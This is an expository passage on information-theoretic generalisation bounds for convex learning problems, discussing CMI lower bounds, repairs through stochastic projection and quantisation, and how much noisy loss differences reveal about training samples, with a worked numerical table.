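The left-hand side is exactly the generalisation error. The right-hand side measures accuracy, so for this problem an accurate learner must have positive generalisation error.

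Suppose μ has length 2ε. The lowest possible loss is −2ε, so an excess loss of at most ε requires W·μ to be at least ε on average. With v = 4ε², the gap is then at least 1/(4εn), which is ε/4 at the efficient sample size n = 1/ε². This is a small advantage for each training example, but W·z typically varies by at most 1/√d on a fresh example. If d is much larger than 1/ε², the advantage is much larger than this variation.

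A learner can't concentrate the advantage in a few examples. In high dimensions the examples are almost at right angles, so the squares of their inner products with W add up to at most about 1, but the excess inner products must add up to at least 1/(4ε). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, reaching that total takes at least about 1/(16ε²) examples.

All this assumes that the learner does well on a whole family of distributions. If it only had to succeed on one known distribution, it could ignore the sample and always output the right answer for that distribution, so its output would contain no information about the training examples.

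### Projecting and quantising the weights

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, reply that the bound can be repaired. Instead of measuring the information in W, they measure it in a compressed substitute and add the difference between the two generalisation errors. The substitute exists only in the proof. For the loss −w·z, it can be as simple as this:

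1. Draw a random vector θ with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, without looking at the data.
2. Keep only the single number θ·W, and quantise it or add a little noise.
3. Multiply the result by θ to get back to d dimensions.

Averaged over θ, (θ·W)(θ·z) equals W·z. Apart from the effect of quantisation, the substitute therefore has the same average loss as W on every example, and so the same generalisation error. A single coarse number contains only a few nats of information, however many weights the model has. The resulting bound is 8/√n for every learner and every data distribution in the unit ball, including the distributions on which the CMI bound of Attias and colleagues stays constant. Sefidgaran and colleagues extend the method to a wider class of problems in which the loss depends on w only through inner products and need not be convex. For these problems the bound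 shrinks like n^(−1/4).

The repaired bound has the right order for the linear loss, but a much simpler argument gives a better bound. The generalisation error is E[W·(M − μ)], and W has length at most 1, so the error is at most the expected length of M − μ, which is at most 1/√n. Livni had already noted that classical methods handle these problems easily. With the quadratic term included, the repaired bound is still 8/√n, although the best learners have a gap of only about 1/n. For n = 10,000, the bound is 0.08 and the gap is about 0.0001.

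Compression makes the analysis work, but it removes no information from the weights W that the learner outputs. An adversary who sees W can still identify much of the training set. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that one could release a compressed model instead. With about 500 ln n random dimensions, its generalisation error is within order 1/n of the original model's, and an adversary who recovers a constant fraction of the sample must also misidentify many fresh examples as training data. They conclude that good generalisation doesn't require memorisation.

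That conclusion is compatible with the lower bounds because the compressed model violates one of their conditions, the original problem's requirement that the weights stay within a ball of radius 1. The model's squared length grows roughly like d divided by the number of dimensions kept. For n = 10,000 and d = n² ln n, its length is about 450. Attias and colleagues also cover learners that may leave the ball, using a modified loss that penalises distance outside it. Under that loss, a model of length 450 would be extremely inaccurate.

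### Information in the losses

The lower bounds for W leave another possibility open. A learner's weights might reveal its sample while its losses reveal little, in which case loss-difference CMI would still give a good bound. Yueksel proves that for a class of convex problems this does not happen. Suppose an observer sees the difference between the two losses in each of the n pairs, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation t added to each difference. For every learner with excess loss at most ε, the information about the selection bits is, in the worst case over the data distributions, of order

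n/(1 + (t/ε)²) bits.

The theorem covers losses that are smooth convex functions of w·z with a non-zero slope at zero, such as the logistic loss, with or without a suitable penalty on w. The learner must keep its weights in the unit ball and be accurate on the whole family of biased-sign distributions. The sample size n must be of the order of the smallest that permits excess loss ε, which is about 1/ε² without a penalty and 1/ε with a quadratic one. For common losses, the number of weights must be at least about 32n. The main results have machine-checked proofs.

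With ridge regularisation, which adds ½|w|² to the loss −w·z, the training loss is lowest at the sample average M, and the excess loss is at most 1/(2n). Each training example z has length 1 and adds z/n to M, so its inner product with M is about 1/n higher than that of the other example in its pair. If the coordinates are unbiased, the remaining variation in the loss difference between the two has standard deviation √(2/(nd)).

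With n = 1,000 and d = 64,000, the training example's advantage is 0.001 and the remaining variation is 0.00018, so the sign of the loss difference identifies the training example in almost every pair. The table shows what happens when noise is added to the loss differences the observer sees. Here ε = 0.0005.

| Noise t | t/ε | Information per pair, bits | Sum over 1,000 pairs, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
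| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 0.89 | 890 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.03 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |

Without noise, the loss-difference bound is as large as it can be. The standard version multiplies the information term by the length of the loss's range, which is 2 here, and gives 2.35, while the true gap is 0.001. Using slightly biased coordinates, Yueksel measured between 0.888 and 0.915 bits of information per pair for ridge and logistic learners with d = 64n and n from 50 to 3,000. For the ridge learner, the range-scaled bound was at least 2.09 throughout, and at n = 3,000 it was about 6,290 times the gap. The theorem guarantees only that the bound stays above some positive constant, and the proven constants are much smaller than these measurements.

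The range is too large a scale here, as it was in the measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the actual loss differences are only about the size of ε. Replacing the range with the root-mean-square difference reduces the bound in the worked example to 0.0012. Keeping the range but observing the losses through noise with standard deviation 2 gives 0.0014. Both are close to the true gap, but the root-mean-square difference, which is 0.00102 here, is itself an upper bound on the gap, so the information term only makes the bound worse.

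The information in the weights also doesn't determine how much noisy losses reveal. Yueksel compares a learner that outputs the sample average M with one that outputs |M|^(−2/3)·M, the best solution when the penalty is ¼|w|⁴ instead of ½|w|². Each vector can be calculated from the other, so they contain the same information about the training data. But the second vector is much longer, so its loss differences are larger. For n = 1,000,000 and noise of 0.0001, the first learner's loss differences reveal at most 300 bits in total for any distribution in the family. The second learner's reveal at least 125,000 bits when the coordinates are unbiased and d is at least 32n.
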